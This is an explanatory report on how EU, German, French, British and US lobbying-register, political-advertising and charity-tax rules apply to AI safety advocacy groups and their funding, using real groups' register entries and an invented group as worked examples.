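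The reform that raised the threshold for naming donors to 10% also stopped registrants from refusing to give financial information. The Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2023) has the old label "Angaben teilweise verweigert" ("information partly refused"). The institute's current entry does not have this label.

Failing to register as required or making false entries can bring a fine of up to €50,000. The Bundestag's administration issued few fines during an initial grace period but now plans to act faster against registrants that hide or falsify information, according to heise online's *Lobbying*. As with the EU register, registrants supply the information themselves.

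### Four AI safety groups in the German register

Four groups that campaign or advise on advanced AI show how different the entries can be. All the financial figures are for 2025.

| Group | First entry | Head office | Lobbying cost | Full-time posts | Total gifts | Named donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 31 January 2022 | California | €0 | 0 | About €38.5 million | Lightcone Foundation |
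| KIRA | 2 January 2024 | Berlin | €110,001–120,000 | 2.25 | €170,001–180,000 | GTR Foundation, Reinhard Wiesemann, Mercator Stiftung |
| ControlAI | 19 January 2026 | Washington | €0 | 0 | €110,001–120,000 | Secure Future Research |
| PauseAI Germany | 28 January 2026 | Halle | €0 | 0 | €0 | None |

KIRA, a Berlin think tank that studies the risks and effects of AI, has the most informative entry. The Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026) shows that the think tank pressed for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI and urged the German government to approve the resulting text in the Council. KIRA also wants Germany to create an AI security institute. One of its three lobbyists had worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. The entry includes a 3-page paper that KIRA sent to the Chancellery and three ministries in March 2025, and a 31-page study on computing capacity that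 it sent to the government and the Bundestag that September.

The disclosure thresholds sometimes narrow the range reported for a gift. KIRA reports a gift of between €10,001 and €20,000 from the Mercator Stiftung. KIRA received at least €170,001 in gifts overall, so it had to name only donors who gave more than €17,000. Unless KIRA named the foundation voluntarily, the gift was between €17,000 and €20,000.

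KIRA is also a charitable body under German tax law, and its lobbying cost equals between 61% and 71% of the gifts it received. A British charity that spent such a large share on lobbying would have to take care not to exceed the limits on political activity.

The Future of Life Institute's entry in the Bundestag Lobbyregister, *Future of Life Institute* (2026), is harder to interpret. It lists three lobbyists and describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, but reports no costs and 0.00 full-time posts. To round to 0.00, the three lobbyists' combined time could be at most about eight hours for the year. Perhaps they had almost no German meetings in 2025, or the institute does not count short conversations as lobbying time. Its EU figure of €446,619 does not contradict the German entry, since it covers a different year and the EU institutions.

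Over 99% of the institute's gifts came from the Lightcone Foundation, as an unrestricted donation of about €38.5 million. Readers can therefore see the immediate source of almost all the money, but not who gave it to the foundation. The institute attaches its audited accounts, which the German register requires but the EU register does not.

Its legislative aims have narrowed. Until October 2025 it declared that it wanted qualified, independent outsiders to test general-purpose AI models, as the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025) records. By June 2026 its only listed aim was a treaty on autonomous weapons.

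PauseAI Germany reports no money. It had 101 members in January 2026, all individuals, and names seven people who lobby for it. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026), it wants international law to ban the development of superintelligence, and governments could lift the ban only with broad scientific consensus and strong public support. It also wants the training of the most powerful models to require approval from an international agency.

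A figure of zero is plausible for a volunteer group that registered in January 2026, but it does not mean that PauseAI's work is unfunded. The German chapter belongs to PauseAI Global, a Dutch foundation that raises money through donations, merchandise and grants, and plans to give small grants to volunteers. If the foundation paid directly for leaflets or staff to support the German campaign, the foundation's donors would not have to appear in the chapter's entry.

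### ControlAI and its one named donor

ControlAI's entry in the German lobby register (R007795) was last changed on 11 November 2026 (Bundestag Lobbyregister, 2026). The registrant is the American organisation, Control AI US Inc (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung*, 2026). The form includes a question about a Berlin office (Deutscher Bundestag, *Informationen zur Vorbereitung der Migration des Registereintrags auf die neue Gesetzeslage 2024*, 2023), but ControlAI gives only an address in Washington. It names one lobbyist, its founder Andrea Miotti.

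ControlAI declared lobbying costs of €0 for February to December 2025, a period before it joined the register. By the summer of 2026, the group said it had briefed more than 400 politicians, including some in Germany. Any money it spent on briefing German politicians in 2026 will probably not appear in the register until 2027.

In those 11 months, ControlAI's American organisation received gifts totalling between €110,001 and €120,000. It reports the only gift it names, from Secure Future Research, in the same range, so its other gifts together came to less than €10,000. Secure Future Research gave the money for general activities and did not restrict its use.

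The donor is almost certainly ControlAI's own British company, Secure Future Research Ltd. The German entry omits "Ltd" and gives no company number or address, so the identification is based only on the name, but an unrelated organisation is very unlikely to share it.

If so, the one gift in ControlAI's entry is a transfer within ControlAI, from the British company to the American one. A German reader can't learn from the entry who funded the British company. The rule on naming donors requires registrants to disclose who gave them the money, and ControlAI appears to have done so correctly. The British company's accounts are unlikely to reveal more, since UK company law does not require accounts to list donors.

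The transfer also went from London to Washington, which may seem surprising in a field with so much American money. The money may not have been British originally, because a British campaign company can take gifts from abroad. The small total suggests that the British company paid for much of ControlAI's work in 2025, or that the American organisation was still at an early stage.

ControlAI and one of its advisers have also given accounts that do not quite match. The Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Amir Benjamin Balde* (2026) shows that a freelance policy adviser registered in March 2026 to lobby the Bundestag and the government for Control AI US Inc. The adviser's work included arranging background talks with politicians and explaining the dangers of superintelligence. ControlAI states in its November entry that it lobbies only for itself and does all the work itself, whereas the Future of Life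 Institute declares that it also uses outside lobbyists. Unless the adviser's contract had ended by November, ControlAI's entry needs correcting.

The description of ControlAI's aims is mild too, referring to safety standards, oversight and dialogue about suitable regulation but not to a ban or superintelligence. ControlAI may be starting with modest requests in Germany, much as its British campaign statement asks for binding regulation. But a member of the Bundestag who read only this entry would not learn that the group's leaders think an international ban is necessary.

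### France and the national patchwork

Many EU countries have their own lobbying rules, which the Council of the EU (2025) describes as "very divergent". France's register is compulsory but, unlike Germany's, contains little information about donors.

The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life has run the French register since 2017. An organisation must register if influencing public decisions is the main or regular activity of one of its managers, employees or members. The activity is regular if they make at least ten contacts in a year. Each year the organisation reports the subjects of its lobbying, the types of official it approached, the number of people involved and a range for what it spent. It does not have to give meeting dates or the officials' names. A lobbyist who fails to make the required declarations can face a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

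In the French register, an organisation that lobbies for clients must name them, but one that lobbies for itself does not have to name its donors. If Backstop, the invented group that wants a ban on superintelligence, opened a Paris office with its American grant, the register could show what it lobbied on and roughly how much it spent. The EU and German registers could also list the grant by name if it exceeded their thresholds.

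### Following money past the registers

For a group's funders, the three registers leave different gaps.

| Register | Funders it names | What a reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Donors above €10,000 and 10% of the total budget | Other donors, and who funds the named ones |
| Germany | Donors above €10,000 and 10% of all gifts | Other donors, exact amounts, and who funds the named ones |
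| France | Clients of paid lobbyists | Who gives to groups that lobby for themselves |

None of the three reliably shows who first provided the money. Lower thresholds would reveal more donors, but they would not have helped with ControlAI's German entry, where one gift already makes up almost the whole total. Identifying the original source there would require a rule that registrants trace transfers within their own organisation and name the outside donors behind them. Such a rule would be fairly easy to apply to two companies under the same leadership, but much harder for an independent foundation with thousands of donors.

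Voluntary disclosure can fill some of the gap. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, names its main funders on its website, starting with Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and states that it takes no money from for-profit organisations. The website gives no amounts, but Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a general support grant to GovAI of $2,995,207 in February 2025.

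Grantmakers' lists can also identify intermediaries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the source of each grant, the project and the charity that receives the money on the project's behalf. For example, it recommends that Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, give $165,000 to a research network through a charity called Ashgro. If the network had to declare its donors in Brussels or Berlin, it might name only Ashgro, and a reader would need the fund's list to trace the money to Tallinn.

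## Rules on paid political advertising

The EU and German registers publish information about a group's funding once a year. The EU's advertising rules require some of the same information with each political advertisement, and they cover advertisements about legislation as well as elections. In Britain, the rules for issue campaigns depend mostly on the medium. A group that exists to win a law on AI cannot advertise on television but faces few restrictions online.

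### What the EU counts as political advertising

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from political actors, such as parties, candidates and elected politicians, or from anyone acting for them, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers messages from anyone else that are "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from the EU to a town council.

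An AI safety group's advertisements would usually count as political advertising only if they met the second definition, which requires a clear and substantial link between the message and the vote or law. Evidence of that link includes the message's content, sponsor, timing, audience and objective, but the message's eventual impact is not enough by itself. A film about the dangers of AI would not become a political advertisement just because it went viral and prompted MEPs to propose an amendment.

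The legislative or regulatory process must produce binding general rules. An advertisement against weakening the AI Act would clearly qualify. An advertisement warning of superintelligence would have a much weaker link to such a process if no public authority was working on a law about it. The same test applies to companies, so an AI developer that bought advertisements calling for a delay to the AI Act would be a political advertiser, though it could still promote its chatbot freely.

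The labelling rules do not cover unpaid social media posts. Personal opinions and journalism are also exempt, unless a third party pays for them. This matters to groups such as ControlAI that work with online creators. If a campaign paid a creator to urge Europeans to support an amendment, the video would be political advertising even if the creator agreed with its message.

### Labels, targeting and foreign sponsors

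The sponsor is the person or body on whose behalf an advertisement appears. It must tell the company selling the advertising whether the message is political, and it is responsible for the accuracy of its answer. If the message is political, the publisher must label it as such, name the sponsor and anyone who ultimately controls the sponsor, and identify the law or vote concerned.

A longer notice, which the label can link to, gives the amount spent, whether the money was public or private, and whether it came from inside or outside the EU. If someone other than the sponsor pays for the advertisement, the notice must name them too, but it need not list the sponsor's donors. The rules also provide for a public database of online political advertisements. The European Commission launched a pilot version only on 12 October 2026, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

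Advertisers and platforms may use personal data to choose who sees an online political advertisement only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people using sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, or target anyone they know to be at least a year below voting age. A non-profit can still send a newsletter to its members and subscribers, provided it does not use personal data to choose who receives which message.

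Only three kinds of sponsor may buy advertising about an election or referendum in the three months before it: EU citizens, permanent residents who can vote in it, and organisations established in the EU that nobody outside the EU ultimately owns or controls. The rule excludes British and American groups, and it would exclude a Belgian association controlled by a London company. It does not stop them from advertising about legislation during those months, unless the advertisement concerns the vote. Member states may set stricter rules.

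A sponsor that breaks the transparency rules can be fined up to 6% of its annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. For a non-profit with a budget of €1 million, the maximum would be €60,000.

### Why Google and Meta withdrew

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024) gave three reasons: the EU's definition of political advertising covered so many issues that Google could not reliably identify every political advertisement, data on local elections was poor, and technical guidance might arrive only months before the rules applied. The Commission did not publish its guidelines until 8 October 2025, two days before the rules took full effect, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*.

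Google's *Update to Political Content policy* (2025) adopts the EU's definition of political advertising, so its ban covers advertisements about legislation. It also covers any advertisement that features a party or a serving politician, so an AI campaign could not pay to promote a clip of a sympathetic MEP. Advertisers have to declare whether their campaigns are political, and those that said yes were due to lose their EU advertising on 22 September 2025 (PPC Land's *Google Ads API enforces new EU political advertising declarations*). The ban also applies to paid political promotions on YouTube.

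Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed on 6 October 2025. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites legal uncertainty and the limits on targeting, which Meta argues would make advertisements less effective and less relevant to viewers. Neither company bans unpaid political posts.

Meta's ban is wider than the law because it includes "social issue" advertisements, which need not concern an election or legislation. Calabrese (2026) notes this difference in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a guide for civil society groups, and adds that TikTok and LinkedIn also refuse political advertisements.

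Most of the evidence on how the bans have affected non-profits comes from the same guide. Facebook froze some groups' existing campaigns, and Meta's offices in different countries gave inconsistent advice. Groups might be allowed to advertise "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change". Many felt pushed towards advertising branded merchandise instead of their policies, and some warned that they would have to lay off staff if they could not raise money online. These reports come from the affected groups and do not include figures for how many lost advertising or how much income they lost. None of the examples concerns AI, but a young campaign that finds its supporters through social media would probably have similar problems.

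Critics disagree about how far the law itself is to blame. Simon, writing for the civil liberties network Liberties before the rules took full effect, warned that vague wording could cover advocacy campaigns and civic discussion. Calabrese thinks the law requires fairly little of non-profits and that the platforms' policies are the real barrier. The two problems are connected, because a broad definition and large fines make a complete ban the safest choice for a platform that earns little from political advertising. Liberties also fears that such bans will move political advertising into less transparent formats instead of stopping it.

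### A paid video about the AI Act

Suppose an MEP proposes to delete the AI Act's rule that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. Backstop, the invented London group that wants a ban on superintelligence, makes a video to ask MEPs to keep the rule. It plans to spend €20,000 of its American grant promoting the video in Belgium and Germany.

The video is political advertising because it is designed to influence a vote on legislation. The EU rules apply even though Backstop is based in London. Neither its location nor its American funding makes the advertisement illegal. Backstop could run it a month before a German state election because it concerns an EU law and not that election. If the video also asked Germans to vote for parties that supported the law, Backstop could not sponsor it.

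The label would name Backstop and identify the proposed change to the AI Act. The notice would give the cost and state that the money was private and came from outside the EU. It would not name the American donor unless the donor controlled Backstop or paid for the advertisement directly.

Under this version of the plan, Backstop's main difficulty would be finding a publisher. The largest online platforms would refuse the advertisement, but Backstop could try newspapers, news websites or posters near the Parliament.

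| Backstop's plan | EU rules | Google and YouTube | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to promote the video | Allowed with a label | Banned | Banned |
| Post the video without paying | Allowed without a label | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay to promote a film on AI risk that mentions no law | Probably not political | Probably allowed | May be banned as a social issue |
| Pay to promote an appeal for donations | Uncertain | Uncertain | Depends heavily on the wording |

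Whether a fundraising advert counts as political is uncertain because it depends partly on what the money is for. Calabrese suggests that an appeal may be political if the group only campaigns, but may not be if the group provides a service. The London Initiative for Safe AI, which provides offices for researchers, should therefore find it easier to advertise for donations than Backstop would.

### Television and radio in Britain

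The Communications Act 2003 bans political advertising on British television and radio throughout the year. A body whose aims are wholly or mainly political may not advertise there, whatever its advertisement says. Other advertisers may not run advertisements with a political aim, such as changing the law in any country or influencing public opinion on a controversial matter. Political parties get free broadcasts instead.

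ControlAI could not buy a television advertisement, even one that only offered viewers a free booklet about AI. An AI company can advertise its products on television and an AI safety charity could ask for donations, but neither could use an advertisement to oppose regulation or call for a new law. In 2005 the regulator, Ofcom, ruled that advertisements by Make Poverty History, a coalition that included many charities, broke the ban on political advertising because they sought to change government policy.

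The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by one vote in *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the most important challenge to it. Animal Defenders International, a non-charitable campaign group, wanted to run a television advertisement against keeping primates in captivity for entertainment. The body that checked advertisements for broadcasters had no objection to the content but refused the advertisement because the group's aims were political. The group lost in the British courts, then argued before the European Court that the ban violated its freedom of expression.

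The court found for the UK by nine votes to eight. The majority accepted that rich organisations could distort public debate by buying time on the most influential media. It reasoned that an exemption for campaign groups would not solve this, because wealthy interests could set up such groups themselves. Limits on spending could fail for a similar reason, and judging each advertisement separately would cause uncertainty and lawsuits. The majority also gave weight to how carefully Parliament had examined the ban. It noted that the group could still appear in programmes, advertise in print and online, or set up a charity to run non-political advertisements.

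The dissenting judges objected that the ban silenced a small campaign group on a matter of public interest, outside any election, because of the kind of body it was. In 2001 the same court had ruled against Switzerland for blocking an animal welfare group's television advertisement under a similar ban, and the dissenters saw no good reason to treat Britain differently. They also did not think that careful debate in Parliament could make an excessive restriction proportionate.

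The majority also thought broadcasting still had a more powerful effect than online media, while some dissenters thought the internet was catching up. The dissenters' view has proved more accurate, which weakens the case for a ban that covers only broadcasting but also means that groups kept off television lose less than they did in 2013.

### Imprints and foreign money online

Since November 2023, Britain's Elections Act 2022 has required a paid online advertisement to carry an imprint if its main purpose is to influence support for parties, candidates or elected politicians, or the result of a referendum. The imprint gives the name and address of the promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter published the material. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's labels for online advertisements about legislation.

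The imprint duty applies all year. An advertisement that only asks for a law against superintelligence would usually not need an imprint, but Backstop's advertised list of candidates who support AI rules would. Unpaid posts need imprints only if they come from certain political bodies, including parties and registered campaigners. The Representation of the People Bill, still before the Lords, would extend the rule on unpaid posts to non-party campaigners too small to register.

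An imprint does not have to state who paid for an advertisement. Rycroft wanted to change this, and also proposed that influencers disclose who pays them for political messages and that the government ban foreign-funded online political advertisements aimed at UK voters. Rycroft thought the £700 allowance for foreign groups was out of date because even a cheap advertisement can now reach a large audience if it goes viral.

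In its July response to the Rycroft review, the government agreed with the aim of the ban on foreign money but set no date. It noted that major platforms had become much less willing to carry political advertising after the EU and Canada introduced new restrictions. A rushed ban could therefore also leave British campaigners unable to advertise online. The government is still considering whether imprints should show who paid, and how the rules should apply to influencers.

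The effect on AI campaigns would depend on how the government defined a political advertisement. If it used the definition from the imprint rules, an American group could still pay for British advertisements about human extinction. A definition like the EU's would cover advertisements for ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, so foreign funders could not pay for them at any time.

### Extending the broadcast ban online

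Lord Doyle's amendment 223 to the same Bill would ban political advertisements on online video and audio services, whoever paid for them. The ban would cover video-sharing sites such as YouTube, streaming services and the radio services on smart speakers, and would apply to advertisements before, during or after a programme. Ofcom would enforce it. A Labour peer and a Conservative peer support the amendment.

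The amendment is meant to extend the television and radio ban, but it uses the definition of political advertising in the imprint rules. ControlAI could therefore probably still pay YouTube to show an advertisement calling for a law on superintelligence, which it could not do on television, but it could not pay for one asking people to vote for MPs who supported the law. Because most social networks let users watch videos, the ban might also cover advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, perhaps even those that contain only text.

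Peers could rewrite the amendment to cover issue campaigns, as the broadcast ban does, and defend the change with the Strasbourg majority's argument that rich groups should not be able to buy influence over public debate. But the majority relied partly on groups barred from television still being able to advertise online, so a ban covering both would be harder to justify.

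## How American money and organisations work under these rules

European law governs how a campaign may use American money once it arrives, but US tax law may already have ruled out the use the campaign most wanted. American charities and foundations must observe limits on lobbying even when they spend abroad, and these limits depend on what kind of organisation the donor is.

### What US tax law lets donors fund

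Many large American gifts come from 501(c)(3) bodies, which are mainly private foundations and public charities. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company, while a public charity usually has many supporters. A public charity may do some lobbying, but a private foundation pays a heavy tax on any lobbying spending. A 501(c)(4) may lobby for its aims without limit.

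Lobbying a foreign legislature counts as lobbying under US charity rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, held in *Rev. Rul. 73-440* (1973) that "legislation" includes the laws of other countries. Under the same ruling, a group does not qualify as a 501(c)(3) if lobbying is a substantial part of its work. It also does not qualify if only legislation can achieve its main objective and it campaigns for that objective instead of publishing nonpartisan research.

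The second of these is very close to the English rule against political purposes. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and believes that nothing less would be enough, so it would probably fail the American test for the same reason that it could not be a charity in England.

US law defines lobbying quite narrowly. The federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) counts speaking to a legislator as lobbying only if the speaker refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A campaigner can therefore tell an MP that superintelligence is dangerous without lobbying, but asking the MP to vote for the bill to ban it counts. An appeal to the public counts only if it also encourages people to act, for example by giving them a petition or their representative's address.

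A research report can conclude that Parliament should pass a particular bill without counting as lobbying, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion and doesn't directly urge them to contact legislators. If a group later sends out the report with such an appeal, the cost of writing it may also count as lobbying, but only the part the group paid in the previous six months. The group can avoid this by first distributing the report widely without the appeal.

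Attempts to influence executive and administrative bodies mostly do not count as lobbying. The European Commission is hard to classify because it both carries out laws and drafts them. Talking to an official who helps to form legislation counts as lobbying if the main purpose is to influence that legislation. An American charity that asked the AI Office to interpret the AI Act strictly would probably not be lobbying, but one that asked the Commission to propose an amendment probably would be.

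Neither Congress nor the IRS has settled whether United Nations bodies count as legislative bodies under US lobbying rules. Alliance for Justice's *International Advocacy* (2024), a fact sheet for American non-profits, suggests that the General Assembly and probably the Security Council do but that the Secretariat does not. A treaty that needs the US Senate's consent becomes "legislation" once the president's representative starts negotiating it with other countries. An American charity could therefore probably press the White House to open talks on a superintelligence treaty without this counting as lobbying.

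Public charities can choose to have a formula set the limit on their lobbying spending. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its charitable work, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. A charity that spent $2 million could use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying, and no more than a quarter of that for appeals to the public. The limit covers lobbying in Washington, London and Brussels together.

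#### Grants from private foundations

A private foundation can support a public charity that lobbies, as long as the grant is not earmarked for lobbying. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a charity receives a general grant and later spends it on lobbying a state legislature, and the foundation owes no tax.

A foundation's grants for a particular project may not exceed the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans to spend $20,000 of a $200,000 project on lobbying, a foundation may give up to $180,000. If it gives the full $200,000, it faces an initial tax of 20% on the last $20,000, and a further tax of 100% on that amount can follow if it does not correct the breach.

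The foundation may rely on the charity's budget until it has reason to doubt it. In another example, a charity planned to spend $50,000 of its $100,000 annual budget on lobbying but spent $90,000. A foundation that knew this and still paid a second instalment of $40,000 would be safe for only $10,000 of it if the charity again spent $90,000 on lobbying.

These rules restrict what a foundation can ask grantees to do more than they restrict what its money makes possible. If a foundation pays for a project's research and rent, the project can spend other donors' money on lobbying.

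Grants to bodies that are not public charities are subject to much stricter rules, called expenditure responsibility. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes the steps. The foundation first looks into the recipient's history and managers. The recipient then promises in writing to report every year, to make its books available and to repay anything it spends on other purposes. It must also promise not to use any of the grant to influence legislation or an election. These rules cover grants to American 501(c)(4)s and, as the IRS's *Grants by private foundations* confirms, to most foreign organisations.

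A foreign charity can avoid this regime if the IRS approves its application for recognition as a public charity, or if an American lawyer, accountant or other tax practitioner advises the foundation in writing that the charity is equivalent to one. The foundation can generally rely on that advice for two tax years, according to the IRS.

A 501(c)(4) can fund lobbying abroad without these problems. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* confirms that tax-exempt status alone does not generally stop such groups from lobbying. Individuals can also pay for foreign lobbying out of taxed income. A campaign for a ban therefore needs donors who do not need a tax deduction, which is consistent with ControlAI's appeal to wealthy individuals for non-deductible gifts.

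### Four routes for $1 million

Suppose an American private foundation wants to spend $1 million (about €850,000) on reducing the risks of advanced AI in Europe. It could give the money to a British charity, to a British company that is not a charity, to a non-profit in Brussels, or to an American public charity with staff in Europe.

| Recipient | What the grant may pay for | What it may not pay for | What European records show |
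|---|---|---|---|
| UK charity with an equivalency opinion | Research, education and limited lobbying that the foundation has not earmarked | Party politics, or lobbying at the foundation's request | The charity's accounts, usually without the donor's name |
| UK non-charitable company | Research, training and balanced public education | Any lobbying or election campaigning | The company's accounts, usually without the donor's name |
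| Brussels non-profit | The same as the UK charity if it has an equivalency opinion, otherwise the same as the UK company | Lobbying at the foundation's request, or any lobbying without an equivalency opinion | The donor's name in the EU register, if the grant is over 10% of the budget |
| American public charity with staff in Europe | Research, education and lobbying within its US limit, if not earmarked | Support for candidates | Its worldwide budget in the EU register, and the donor's name only if the grant is over 10% of it |

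#### A British charity

An American foundation's grant to a British charity must satisfy both British and American limits on political work. The Charity Commission lets an established charity spend all its resources on political activity for a time, but an American adviser could not treat the charity as equivalent to an American one during such a campaign, because lobbying would be a substantial part of its work. A British charity that depends on American foundations may therefore be less free to lobby than the Commission allows.

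The grant also brings no Gift Aid, but this may matter little to research charities. The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows that the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research, isn't recognised for Gift Aid.

As Rycroft notes, British charities do not have to disclose their donors. Grants from an American foundation can still be found in its annual tax return, Form 990-PF, which is public and lists the name and address of every grant recipient.

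#### A British company

Expenditure responsibility applies if the company is Backstop, the invented London group that wants a ban on superintelligence. Backstop could use the $1 million to study how hospitals should prepare for AI failures and to publish a fair-minded report on whether a ban would work. It could not use the money to brief MPs on a bill to introduce a ban, although British law would allow this.

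Backstop's existing American grant could pay for those briefings because it comes from a 501(c)(4). The grant is also harder to trace, which may be true in general of money that can pay for lobbying. A 501(c)(4) does not have to publish its donors' names, and its annual return, like a public charity's, usually gives the region, purpose and amount of a foreign grant but not the recipient's name.

#### A Brussels non-profit

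This route is the most likely to put the foundation's name in a European record. An association with a budget of €2 million, for example, would have to name the foundation and the amount in its entry in the EU Transparency Register.

The association could also advertise against weakening the AI Act if the foundation had made a general grant and left that decision to the association. The advertisements would carry the usual notice about foreign money.

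#### An American charity's own staff

The simplest route for the foundation is to give the grant to an American charity. The foundation then needs no equivalency opinion and doesn't have to exercise expenditure responsibility. The charity can decide to spend the grant on employees in London and Brussels, but it must count those employees' lobbying towards its American limit.

In Britain these employees can meet ministers without registering as lobbyists, but the charity that employs them can spend only £700 on regulated election activity. In Germany the charity would probably have to register if it lobbied regularly. In Brussels it would have to join the lobbying register to meet senior officials, but with a worldwide budget of €20 million it would not have to name a donor who gave €850,000.

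Whether a foundation that pays a lobbyist's salary appears in the EU register could therefore depend on the size of the organisation that employs the lobbyist, which has little to do with how much influence the money buys. A journalist who checked only the EU register would miss many of the largest groups' donors.

### When a foreign government is behind the money

Britain has a separate register, the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, for people who try to influence its politics on the orders of a foreign state. The scheme began on 1 July 2025, and its main part, the political influence tier, covers every country except Ireland.

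According to the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS)* (2025), a person or group must register if they have an arrangement with a foreign power in which it directs them to carry out political influence activities in the UK, unless an exemption applies. These activities include approaching ministers, MPs or senior officials to influence a decision, and publishing material to influence politics without making clear that a foreign power is behind it.

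American philanthropic funders normally don't meet the first condition, because they are not foreign powers. A foreign power is a head of state, a government or one of its agencies, a regional or local authority, or a governing party. A private foundation is none of these, even if it firmly directs its grantees. *The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme is coming* (2023), from the British development charity network Bond, gave the Gates Foundation as an example of a funder that would fall outside the scheme, when the guidance was still in draft.

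The government originally planned for the UK's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme to cover foreign companies, charities and other private bodies as well as foreign powers, but ministers narrowed it to foreign powers while the National Security Act 2023 was going through Parliament. The American equivalent, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, can apply to people who act for foreign private organisations.

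Government money does not automatically require registration either. Registration is required only if there is a direction, meaning an order or instruction that the recipient is under some obligation to follow. A request can count as a direction if it comes with a reward or a threat, but an unrestricted grant does not.

The Home Office's *Sector-specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) gives the example of a mental health charity that asks a foreign health ministry for a grant, explaining that it will use the money to lobby British politicians for better employment protection. The ministry agrees. The charity doesn't have to register, because the plan was its own. This protects charities that find foreign support for something they already wanted to do. It also means a foreign government can pay for lobbying in Britain without appearing on the register, provided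 it waits for a suitable applicant and adds no conditions.

Suppose the US Department of Commerce offered Backstop $1 million on condition that it persuade the technology secretary to adopt American standards for testing AI. Backstop would have to register the arrangement within 28 days, as it would if the money came from California's state government. If the department instead paid an American non-profit to arrange the lobbying, and the non-profit passed some of the money to Backstop, only the non-profit would have to register. Before starting work, Backstop should check that the non-profit had done so.

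An AI group could also fall under the scheme through an informal deal, such as an embassy's promise to promote the group's work if it opposed a bill. The maximum penalty for failing to comply is two years in prison. Bond's *The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme soon goes live* (2025) points out that a charity's trustees are collectively responsible for complying.

The Home Office does not count the EU or its institutions as foreign powers, but it does count each member state apart from Ireland. Backstop would therefore have nothing to register if the European Commission paid it to argue for EU-style AI rules in Westminster, but it would have to register the same work if the German government paid for it.

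An enhanced tier applies to states and bodies that the government considers a particular risk. In July 2025 these came from Russia and Iran, according to the Home Office's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025). People must register almost any activity that these states or bodies direct in the UK before it begins. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

Many of the people Rycroft consulted thought the scheme was a step forward, but Rycroft also heard a lot of concern about how rigorously the authorities enforce it. This hardly matters for AI safety groups at present, since most of their American money is private.

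#### The proposed EU directive

The EU has no equivalent law yet. In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying on behalf of countries outside the EU, as part of a package to protect democracy from covert foreign influence. People who lobby for such a country, usually for payment, would have to join a national register and disclose which country they work for and how much they receive. Unlike joining the Transparency Register, this would be a legal duty, enforced by fines.

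Like the British scheme, the proposal concerns states. It covers foreign governments and public authorities, and other bodies whose actions can be attributed to them. It would cover an association that the US or British government paid to brief members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on the AI Act, but not an American foundation that made its own decisions.

Under the Commission's text, general funding is also not payment for lobbying if the recipient would have received it whether or not it lobbied. This helps groups with unrestricted grants. A more difficult case would be a research institute that received US government money for testing AI models and also urged MEPs to require such tests. A national regulator would have to decide whether the money and the lobbying were connected.

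Many non-profits have opposed the directive since before it was published. They fear that a register of people who work for foreign states will make any group with foreign money look suspect, and that governments hostile to civil society will use it to justify harsher laws of their own. The Commission responded by limiting the proposal to lobbying services and including safeguards against stigma. Those safeguards would depend on the national authorities running the registers, some of which the critics particularly distrust.

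The Council of the EU has agreed its position on the directive but must still settle a final text with the European Parliament, and member states would then have to write the rules into national law. AI groups therefore have no duties under the directive now, and its final scope could differ from the Commission's proposal.

### Three ways to arrange a transatlantic group

ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) all work on both sides of the Atlantic, but each has a different structure.

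| | ControlAI | Future of Life Institute | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American body | 501(c)(4) | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(3) |
| How it works in Europe | Through a separate British company | Through its own staff | Through a British subsidiary |
| US limit on its lobbying | None | Yes | Yes |
| Largest funder it names | Its own British company, in the German register | Lightcone Foundation, in the German register | Open Philanthropy, on its website |

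ControlAI's structure gives it the most political freedom. ControlAI says its work includes draft bills for both Britain and the United States, and neither its British company nor its American 501(c)(4) has to limit how much of this it does. However, a private foundation could give to either body only by exercising expenditure responsibility, so it could not pay for the campaign for a ban.

The Future of Life Institute can take unrestricted foundation grants and use part of them for lobbying in Brussels. If it uses the formula for public charities, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying worldwide, far less than it could afford. The €446,619 it declared for EU advocacy in 2024 would take up just over half of that limit if all of it counted as lobbying. Some of it probably didn't, because the EU register includes research and conversations with officials that are not lobbying under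 US law.

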